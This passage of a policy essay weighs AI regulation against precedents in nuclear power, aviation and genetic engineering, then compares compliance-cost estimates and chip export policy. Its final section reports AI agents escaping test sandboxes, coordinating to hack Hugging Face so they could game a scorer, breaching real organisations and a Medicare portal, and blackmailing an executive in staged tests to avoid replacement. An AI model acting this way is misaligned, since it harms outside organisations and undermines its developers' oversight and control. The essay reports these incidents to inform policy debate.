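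Nuclear safety rules dealt only with the dangers of nuclear power, while other power stations kept killing people through air pollution. *Electricity Generation and Health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) puts deaths per terawatt-hour in Europe at about 25 for coal, three for gas and less than 0.1 for nuclear. A large reactor produces roughly eight terawatt-hours a year. On those figures, generating the same electricity from coal would kill about 200 people a year, and from gas about 20.

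Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. An early version of a study by Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated the cost at $12 billion a year, including the cost of about 1,100 deaths from air pollution. The published version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution deaths.

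Germany closed its reactors because of a political decision to abandon nuclear power, so the closures are better evidence against bans than against safety standards. The American record is harder to interpret because demand for electricity slowed in the 1970s and interest rates rose, so utilities would have cancelled some reactors under any rules. Still, an agency that counts only the deaths its own industry might cause will tend to accept too much harm elsewhere. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it delayed a medical system without considering the patients the system would have helped.

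### Commercial aviation

Airlines provide the best case for safety rules. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that a passenger's chance of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a drop by a factor of about 39. Meanwhile, passenger numbers rose from roughly 300 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019.

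Regulation isn't the only reason flying became safer, since jet engines, radar and weather forecasting also improved. But the regulatory system is unusually good at finding and correcting faults. Government investigators independent of the regulator look for the cause of each serious crash, and regulators can then order every airline to fix the same fault. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially. Airlines also have a strong commercial interest in safety because people who are afraid to fly don't buy tickets.

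The United States also deregulated its airlines in 1978. Until then, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. In 40 years, it didn't let in a single new major airline. Congress removed the controls on fares and routes but kept the safety rules, which a separate agency enforced. Median fares fell by almost 40% in real terms between 1980 and 2005, according to the Government Accountability Office, and flying continued to get safer. Supporters of AI deregulation and supporters of frontier safety rules can both use parts of this approach as a model.

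Strict certification also makes a new airliner extremely expensive to develop, which is one reason Boeing and Airbus dominate the market for large jets. It gives manufacturers a reason to present a new aircraft as a small change to an old one. Boeing did this with the 737 MAX, partly to spare airlines from retraining pilots in simulators, and regulators had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that many pilots knew nothing about pushed the planes' noses down. AI rules that apply only to "new" models would create a similar incentive, and the forum post *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that AI companies will pass off a more dangerous model as a slightly improved old one.

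### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

In July 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They feared, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape from a laboratory. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines based on this agreement in June 1976 and began to relax them within a few years as no evidence of harm appeared.

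The guidelines on recombinant DNA seem to have hindered innovation only modestly. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, started in 1976 and made human insulin in bacteria in 1978. It had an approved drug with its partner Eli Lilly in 1982. The guidelines did affect the race to make insulin. Genentech's team used synthetic DNA, which the guidelines treated leniently. A rival team from Harvard used human DNA and had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England, where it failed.

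It's harder to say what the precautions achieved. No known epidemic has come from this kind of research, but that would also be true if the experiments had been harmless from the start. Most biologists now think the original fears were exaggerated.

The organisers left biological weapons, the more serious danger, off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to develop such weapons through genetic engineering, in violation of a treaty it had signed in 1972. Voluntary rules among careful scientists did nothing to restrain the Soviet government.

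### The argument that AI rules raise extinction risk

Some people who take extinction seriously still oppose AI regulation because they expect governments to make the danger worse. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) argues that politicians have little reason to care about global risks that lie beyond their term of office, but do have reasons to please organised groups and to develop AI for their own purposes. Rules meant to prevent catastrophe may therefore end up protecting established companies.

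*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (1a3orn, 2023) makes a similar case through four short stories. In the first, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager makes her work on facial recognition because the law requires it. In the second, a regulator refuses computing power to a small safety project while approving requests from defence contractors that know how to fill in its forms. In the third, the United States bans advanced AI out of fear, so research moves to less careful countries, where it catches up within four years. In the last, a licensing law eliminates freely available models and leaves a few companies with most of the economy. 1a3orn strongly expects more than one of these patterns if heavy regulation passes, though the stories aren't predictions.

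Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Tabarrok that most supporters of regulation already know it often goes wrong, but support it because they think doing nothing is worse, much as a surgeon may operate on a patient who would otherwise die. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that rules strict enough to reassure the most worried people had a significant chance of leading to totalitarianism, or of putting governments in charge of alignment work that companies would do better. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% should therefore be much more wary of such rules than someone who puts it at 80%.

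Another commenter asked why companies that care about next quarter's profits would handle extinction better than governments do. Tabarrok answered that owners care about the distant future because it affects what their assets are worth today. A farmer about to retire won't ruin the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm.

The farm is a good example of damage that the owner pays for, but most of the harm from extinction would fall on other people. If a company is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders would lose $1 trillion. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. The shareholders' financial loss would be about 0.03% of that. Executives have a personal reason to prevent extinction too, but so do politicians.

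### How the argument fares against the record

These histories suggest that governments misjudge risks, but not that they always ignore distant ones. American officials adopted rules for genetic engineering before it had harmed anyone. With nuclear power, governments worried a great deal about rare accidents and too little about everyday air pollution from fossil fuels. An AI regulator might likewise focus on whatever danger is easiest to picture.

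The record of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new competitors out of the US airline industry for 40 years, strongly supports the fear of regulatory capture. But US airline safety rules worked much better over the same period. The board could decide which airlines competed, and that is the decision established companies most want to influence. A licensing system for AI would give a regulator similar power, while a duty to report incidents would give it much less.

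Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He named regulatory capture as a serious risk in the policies under discussion in 2024, and said his disillusionment about it was part of why he left OpenAI. He would start by making companies tell the public what their internal systems can do and explain in writing why they believe those systems are safe, so that outsiders could at least see a bad argument. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* also favours modest rules, partly because they can expose frightening behaviour before it's too late, but it warns that companies forced to follow their own safety plans may write plans that commit them to nothing. The 737 MAX crashes show that this kind of compliance on paper can kill people even under a mature regulator.

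The record is less clear about whether strict rules drive research abroad. The GDPR seems to have moved some investment out of Europe. But Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic experiments in 1976, passed its own safety rules the next year and later became one of the world's biggest centres of biotechnology. A temporary halt followed by clear rules is very different from the permanent ban in 1a3orn's story. That story is a better argument against a ban by one country than against testing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) rejects the belief that a country becomes safer by removing its safeguards to win the AI race.

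People who accept that some rules are needed still disagree about when to pass them. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would avoid overregulation for now while building up the government's ability to regulate well later. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, is frustrated by writers who say that targeted rules against AI catastrophe are needed and then oppose the actual bills. The Asilomar example supports starting early with rules that officials can loosen. Tightening rules later can be expensive, as it was for some American utilities that had to redesign half-built nuclear plants. Rule changes should cost AI developers less, because a model takes months to train, whereas a nuclear plant can take a decade to build.

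Deregulation wouldn't keep governments out of AI. A state that passes no safety rules can still build military systems or privately pressure companies. So the worry that governments will handle powerful AI badly is partly an argument for rules that limit governments themselves.

### Why no earlier case had extinction at stake

None of these industries could have killed everyone. A reactor accident can poison a region, and an airliner crash can kill hundreds of people, but the damage then stops. An engineered germ comes closer because it can spread, though it would be extremely hard for even a pandemic to kill everyone.

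Successful safety regulation in other industries is a limited guide to preventing extinction from AI. Flying became safe partly because investigators had thousands of crashes to study, but a regulator can learn about extinction only from smaller incidents that happen first. Preventing extinction also requires a higher success rate. An aviation regulator that catches 95% of dangerous faults saves many lives, but if 20 AI models were each capable of ending humanity, catching 19 of them would not be enough.

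Courts and insurers can sometimes replace regulators, but they would be useless after human extinction because nobody would be left to sue or be paid. Humanity's survival so far does not prove that past precautions were adequate, since people can only look back on a history in which they survived.

The closest precedent is the Manhattan Project. Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, its physicists considered whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it couldn't. They worked in secret, with no outside regulator to check the result, but they had well-tested physics to rely on. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a system more capable than people would do.

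## What AI rules cost and what else holds back the gains

Estimates of what AI rules cost are rougher than the studies of apps, airlines and reactors because most AI rules have barely taken effect. The estimates still show that frontier safety rules cost a few very rich companies a small share of their spending, while application rules cost each business less but apply to tens of thousands of businesses.

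### The one per cent estimate

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, late 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the danger from superintelligence seriously, tried to estimate the cost of frontier safety rules. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. All three mostly require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass deaths, and report alarming results to the government.

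Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run tests of this kind, and Alexander puts their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries, so he assumed that a developer would spend $25 million. That is at most 0.1% of the $25 billion to $75 billion he guessed it would cost to train OpenAI's GPT-6. People who work at AI labs told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% in total. He added perhaps another 1% for what safety advocates are likely to ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

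If training costs 2% more, a tenfold American advantage in compute over China shrinks to about 9.8-fold. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, the extra 2% shortens that lead by three to six days.

His guess at the cost of training looks much too high. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that training programmes for 2026's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and projects $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027, based partly on a consultancy's figures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) had forecast that costs would reach about $10 billion in the generation after 2024's models. These figures don't cover everything a developer spends, but they are well below $25 billion.

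If a model costs $1 billion to train, $25 million of testing is 2.5% of that. The same tenfold mark-up for delay and complexity would make it 25%, and the American advantage would fall from tenfold to eightfold. By Alexander's conversion, that is a loss of five to ten weeks. This reading is pessimistic, because the lab employees gave him a share of training cost, not a dollar amount. But his conclusion depends on a poorly supported number, and the loss could be weeks instead of days.

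### Whether delay costs more than the bill

In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the writer Rohit Krishnan argues that Alexander measured the wrong thing. He gives the example of Facebook's legal department, which he puts at about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees. That is 2.5% of the staff, but he thinks the department slows the business by far more than that because everyone else has to wait for it. He allows that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth the delay. He also worries that compliance work will put off talented young researchers, and that rules accumulate and rarely go away.

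The Facebook example is weak evidence. In the Strange Loop Canon comments, Krishnan said he had pieced the Facebook number together and that it probably included people who aren't lawyers. He gave no measure of how much they slow the company. Another commenter, who knows many AI researchers, doubted the point about talent. They said compliance work on frontier models is mostly applied research into testing, which people are generally happy to do.

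Alexander replied that his estimate already included delay. He had multiplied the direct cost by ten to account for it, so adding more for friction would count it twice. Krishnan answered that friction isn't like a tax. He was willing to accept 1% to 2% as the extra cost, but thought rules also limit how fast an organisation can move.

Krishnan is right to distinguish spending money from losing time. A rich company can pay 2% more and still release its model on the same day, but if a law makes it wait a month for permission, its money doesn't shorten the wait. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require disclosure and reports, not permission, so Alexander's estimate fits them fairly well. Krishnan's objection is much stronger against a licensing system or an audit that a company has to pass before release.

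As another commenter pointed out, the leading labs already do most of what Alexander lists. That reduces both the cost and the safety that the laws add.

Krishnan and Alexander disagree more deeply about the benefits of regulation. Krishnan doubts that the rules now being proposed would do much to prevent a catastrophe. Alexander tentatively accepts that regulation is useless or mildly harmful in most possible futures, but he thinks it prevents extinction or something similarly terrible in enough of the others to justify a slowdown of 1% or 2%. Neither has evidence on how much any particular rule lowers the risk.

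### What application rules cost in the United States

Alexander was much more worried about rules on how AI is used. Colorado's 2024 act would have required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it for discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. He expected that under such a law some small organisations would never adopt AI and big companies with good legal teams would take over some markets.

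California has the most detailed official cost estimates. The state commissioned economists to estimate the cost of its new privacy rules, and Rinehart (2025) reviews their results in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The economists assumed that a risk assessment would take a firm 120 hours in the first year, at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Giving consumers notice of automated decisions and a way to opt out would take a programmer 240 to 360 hours, or about $22,000 to $33,000. Depending on the scenario, between 13,000 and 52,000 firms would have to comply. Averaged across scenarios, the estimated total cost in the first year was $207 million for risk assessments and $835 million for the rules on automated decisions. Each later year would cost 15% to 30% as much.

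Rinehart estimates that the rules on automated decisions would cost between $18 billion and $28 billion over ten years, which looks ten times too high. One year at $835 million followed by nine at $125 million to $250 million, discounted at his rate of 2%, comes to between $1.8 billion and $2.8 billion. His total for the risk assessments is too high by the same factor. He also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours, and their figures were mostly higher than the officials', but chatbot estimates are weak evidence of what businesses will spend.

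Reporting rules for frontier developers would cost very little by comparison. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from these companies and estimated that they would take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies. That is about 333 hours per company, or $33,500 if lawyers do all the work at the wage California's economists used. Trade groups said the estimate was much too low, and the head of one payments company suggested a cost of up to $815,500 a year. Even that would be less than 0.2% of the cost of a $500 million training programme.

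The most alarming figures come from business groups. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce quote a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion of output by 2030 because of its AI act. The projection comes from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-enterprise research group whose report mostly leaves out the law's effects on consumers. The Chamber applied the same method to the whole country. It estimated that 92,000 jobs could disappear if similar rules slowed small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17%. The loss could reach 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP if the rules lowered productivity by 1%.

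The Chamber assumed the fall in productivity when it built its model; nobody observed it. The numbers are also hard to reconcile, since 1% of a roughly $30 trillion economy is about $300 billion. Crenshaw and Richards mention a coffee shop owner who will hesitate to use AI, but Colorado exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its risk assessments, according to S&P Global. Nobody can check the projection against actual results, because Colorado replaced the act before it took effect.

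Differences between states' rules add a cost that none of these figures measures well. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that a business using AI to screen job applicants, write to patients and decide insurance coverage may have to follow three separate sets of rules, possibly all from one state. A single federal standard would help such a business only if it also replaced the separate rules for each use.

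### The seventeen per cent figure and the EU AI Act

The most quoted estimate in this debate is that compliance with the EU's AI Act accounts for 17% of the cost of an AI system. DataGuidance reported in 2021 that the figure came from a study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, paid for by the European Commission. The study came out three years before the law was final. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still repeats the figure, and The App Association (2025), a trade group, has used it to warn about American state laws, which impose different duties.

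The 17% figure is for AI systems that the law calls "high-risk" and regulates heavily. The Commission expected these to be 5% to 15% of all AI applications. If they account for the same share of spending, 17% of their cost is only about 1% to 2.5% of all spending on AI.

The Center for Data Innovation estimated much higher costs. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller writes that the law would also cut AI investment by almost 20% and cost a smaller firm up to €400,000 for a high-risk system. The Center belongs to a think tank that Tech Monitor calls pro-industry. CEPS (2021) responded publicly that the Center had based its figures on the CEPS study. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, criticise the Commission's analysis and comment on the Center's.

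The Commission itself estimated that a company providing high-risk systems would pay at most about €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 in some cases to have the system checked. It assumed that the company already follows standard business procedures, which probably explains much of the gap between €10,000 and €400,000. A firm that has to build a quality-control system from nothing will pay far more.

Four years later, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reported that there were still "no reliable calculations" of compliance costs, since most of the law did not yet apply. The Commission had surveyed companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the law early, and got 44 responses.

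They estimated from that survey that costs would rise by 34% if Europe's standards bodies did not finish the technical standards on time. The average is 34% only if the 40% of respondents who named no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Without them, the average is about 57%, and the extra cost across the EU would be roughly €113 million to €340 million a year, instead of the €68 million to €204 million that the Commission reported.

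The Commission used these estimates to support a package of amendments, a version of which became law in July 2026. It expected the package to save between €297 million and €433 million a year. At least half of that would come from no longer requiring companies to make sure their staff understand AI, a saving guessed at €1,000 per company. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) notes that the Commission did no separate impact assessment of the package.

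Europe could make nearly all of these savings without changing its safety rules for companies that build the most capable models.

| Rules | Estimated cost | Who produced or paid for the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American frontier safety rules | 1% to 2% of training costs | Alexander, a supporter of such rules |
| California's rules on risk assessments and automated decisions | About $1 billion in the first year | Economists working for the state |
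| Colorado-style rules in every state | 92,000 to 713,000 jobs | The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for checks | The European Commission, which proposed the law |
| EU AI Act, whole economy | €31 billion over five years | The Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry think tank |

The estimates mostly lean the way one would expect from the people who made them. None of them counts what the rules might prevent.

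### Chip exports to China

Export policy could change the American lead over China far more than any of these rules. Alexander cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which projected how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no chip smuggling, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about 1.7 times as much if the government let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China directly.

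By Alexander's conversion, a fall from tenfold to 1.7-fold is worth nine to 18 months, about 90 times the effect of a 2% rise in training costs. That overstates the immediate loss, because the projections cover only the chips each country adds in one year, and American companies would keep the chips they already have. But the difference between the two effects would be very large even if the projections were badly wrong.

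Shortly after Alexander wrote, the US moved towards allowing chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its newest, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case. These changes made the 1.7-fold scenario more possible, but Nvidia's accounts showed little sign of it. In August 2026 the company's forecast for the next quarter still assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China, HotHardware reported.

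Supporters of exports argue that Chinese companies will stay dependent on American chips if they can buy them, and will build their own industry if they can't. Alexander replies that China's government wants self-sufficiency either way, so it would use American chips while developing its own. Krishnan, who disagrees with Alexander on much else, also thinks the export restrictions are probably good, even though they help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei.

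Export controls are themselves a strict form of regulation. A politician whose top priority is beating China should defend them before worrying about SB 53. Some of the loudest opponents of safety rules have instead worked to loosen the controls, including David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser when Alexander wrote.

### How long a lead lasts

Abiri argues that deregulation would not be worthwhile even if it sped up American companies, because leads in AI don't last. In January 2024 the best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular ranking based on users' votes. By February 2025 the gap was 1.7%. It narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much compute and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to researchers changing jobs, companies publishing their models, and later developers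 copying results for much less than they first cost.

Some of that convergence reflects the limits of the tests. Abiri also cites an exam on which the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, but once the best models get nearly everything right, there is little room left for a gap. He relies partly, too, on the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that matched a leading American model after reportedly spending $6 million on training, though he concedes that full development probably cost much more. Alexander thinks most claims that Chinese models use compute more efficiently come from miscounting chips.

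Newer evidence supports Abiri's main point. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the most advanced models. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so that gap roughly indicates how far behind China is. It is at the short end of the AI Futures Project's estimate of a four-to-eight-month lead over China.

If America's compute advantage gives it a lead of four months instead of one to two years, a 2% rise in training costs shortens that lead by about one day. A shorter lead makes the direct cost of a rule matter less and the delay that Krishnan worries about matter more.

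Abiri concludes that governments which remove safety rules accept lasting risks for a temporary advantage. That's persuasive unless, as Aschenbrenner fears, falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. But if leads disappear quickly, small lags should too, so a country that slows down briefly for safety shouldn't expect to stay behind. Making up the lost time would be harder if no other country had gone ahead for it to copy.

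He also disputes the idea that China has no AI rules. Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators finished a security review. By March 2025, 346 AI services had completed China's registration process. An American company that faces only disclosure rules can release a chatbot more easily than Baidu could.

His claim that good regulation speeds up innovation is less convincing. He cites a finding that 57% of institutional investors see clear rules as the main driver of market growth, but it comes from a survey about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, not AI. His best example is the American drug regulator, whose median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let it charge fees and gave it deadlines. That shows that a well-funded agency can be much faster than a poorly funded one, but not that companies would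 develop drugs more slowly if the agency didn't exist. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do harm, and says America's 2010 banking reform raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

### Whether regulation is what limits AI

AI progress sped up before the US government began to remove regulation, which suggests that regulation was not the main thing holding it back. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of AI capability, which combines the results of many tests, rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The speedup began nine months before Trump returned to office, while Biden's order on reporting safety tests was still in force.

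AI progress didn't clearly speed up again after Trump's 2025 orders. Epoch estimated the pace at about 15 points a year using data up to December 2025, and at about 14 points a year since September 2024 using data up to September 2026.

This compares only before and after, without a similar country that kept its rules as a control. Companies were also spending more on compute and learning to train models to reason at length, which probably explains much of the acceleration. There were also few federal rules for Trump's orders to remove. The index shows that AI could advance very quickly without deregulation, but not what would have happened under stricter laws.

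Frontier AI companies spend far more on equipment and people than on compliance. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts chips and other hardware at roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model, and research staff at another quarter to half. The cost of the final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so at that rate it rises by 2% every six days anyway.

Electricity is harder to buy quickly. A large data centre needs as much power as a city, and it can't open until someone has built the power plants and lines and the grid operator has agreed to connect it. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals. Some of these limits come from regulation, and faster permits would ease them, so deregulators have a stronger case on infrastructure than on safety testing. But faster permits wouldn't shorten manufacturers' long waiting lists for turbines and transformers.

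### Why benefits arrive more slowly than capability

Most businesses don't yet use the AI that already exists. The US Census Bureau found that 22% of firms were using AI in July 2026, up from 18% about eight months earlier. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms.

Using AI doesn't guarantee a financial return either. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) rose from 27% to 40% in a year. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. These figures are based on what companies told the consultancy, so they may miss small or indirect gains.

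Application rules could explain some of the slow adoption. In a survey that the Chamber of Commerce quotes, one-third of small business owners said they would use AI less if they faced rules like those in Colorado and California. The European Commission's consultations found that companies were often more troubled by not knowing which rules applied to them than by the rules themselves. Clear guidance would help reduce that uncertainty without the need to repeal any rules.

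Company size seems to matter more than law, though. According to the Commission, 41% of large companies in the EU use AI, compared with 13.5% of all companies with ten or more employees, even though they all operate under the same EU laws. Large companies can comply with those laws more easily, but they also have more data, more technical staff and more money to spend on experiments.

Software gives the clearest sign that something other than regulation is limiting the gains from AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but raised software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code, fix it and persuade people to use it. If writing code takes about 36% of the time needed for a release, and the other work gets no faster, writing code 2.8 times as fast produces only 1.3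 times as many releases. Most software needs no licence and faces few rules about AI, so repealing those rules would do little to bring more software to users.

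## How AI systems and their developers behaved in 2025 and 2026

The harm AI rules might prevent depends on how AI systems behave, and before 2026 there was little evidence of that outside staged tests. In June 2025, Anthropic put 16 models from several companies into fictional offices and found that some would blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. Sceptics could fairly answer that the researchers had written a scenario that made blackmail likely. In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations without their developers intending it.

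### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran the agents in environments it believed were sealed. Some of the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI let two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up. About 700 of them joined the attack.

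The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Some tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents had found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would reject answers produced that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer didn't check for this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

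The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its agents were involved, and it told the public on 21 July.

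OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving each other messages in mid-May. Some had reached the internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June an alarm led staff to a test in which agents were using a message board, but the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The leaders in charge of incident response hadn't understood that the agents were communicating.

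### Three breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models had broken into three real organisations in six of those runs, starting in April. Anthropic had asked the models to attack fictional targets and told them they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor.

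In the most serious case, a model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to continue its attack. Anthropic found the breaches on 23 and 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then hadn't noticed the breaches.

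The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised a real company and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. This is mildly encouraging, though Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. Muncaster (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, that the company had since found a fourth.

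### The Australian Medicare portal

The Australian case did less damage but is harder to dismiss, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. OpenAI had given it a research question about medical spending. The agent broke into a Medicare statistics website after the site blocked its access to some information.

The OpenAI agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

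The delay in reporting the breach caused more anger than the damage. The break-in happened early on the morning of 19 June, Australian time, according to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff read the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Australia announced the breach on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

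| Incident | Time before the developer knew | Time before the public knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face (from 11 July) | 9 days | 5 days, or 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | About three to four months | About three to four months |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | 97 days |

### How many other incidents there were

There were other cases besides these three. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. That number is less surprising because the companies run so many tests that even very rare misbehaviour would produce many incidents. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it checked, and OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. Anthropic's rate can't be applied to OpenAI, though, because most runs don't involve hacking.

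California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had made only 27 such incidents public. These incidents did not necessarily involve hacking, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Meta and Anthropic have both said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

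People have also started to suspect AI in accidents that it probably didn't cause. After outages in November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence was responsible. Investigations pointed instead to a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

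### What developers promised and what they did

Anthropic had weakened its main safety promise a few months before these incidents came to light. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The racing models predict this behaviour. The exception applies in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

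Both companies nevertheless paused some work that summer. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped work several times. Before it knew about the Hugging Face attack, it suspended its staff's access to a model built for long tasks because the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. It restored limited access after adding safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). After the attack, it shut down the research model mainly responsible, paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

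Those measures didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Later that month Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

The companies paused even though doing so was expensive. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". This is evidence against the strongest version of the racing argument, which holds that competition prevents any company from stopping. But OpenAI's September pause lasted only 11 days, whereas the plans in Gan's pacing model stop development for between 7.5 months and a year. Most of the pauses also followed a failure, so they show that companies will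 stop to repair a known fault, but they are weak evidence that a company would stop because of a danger it only expected.

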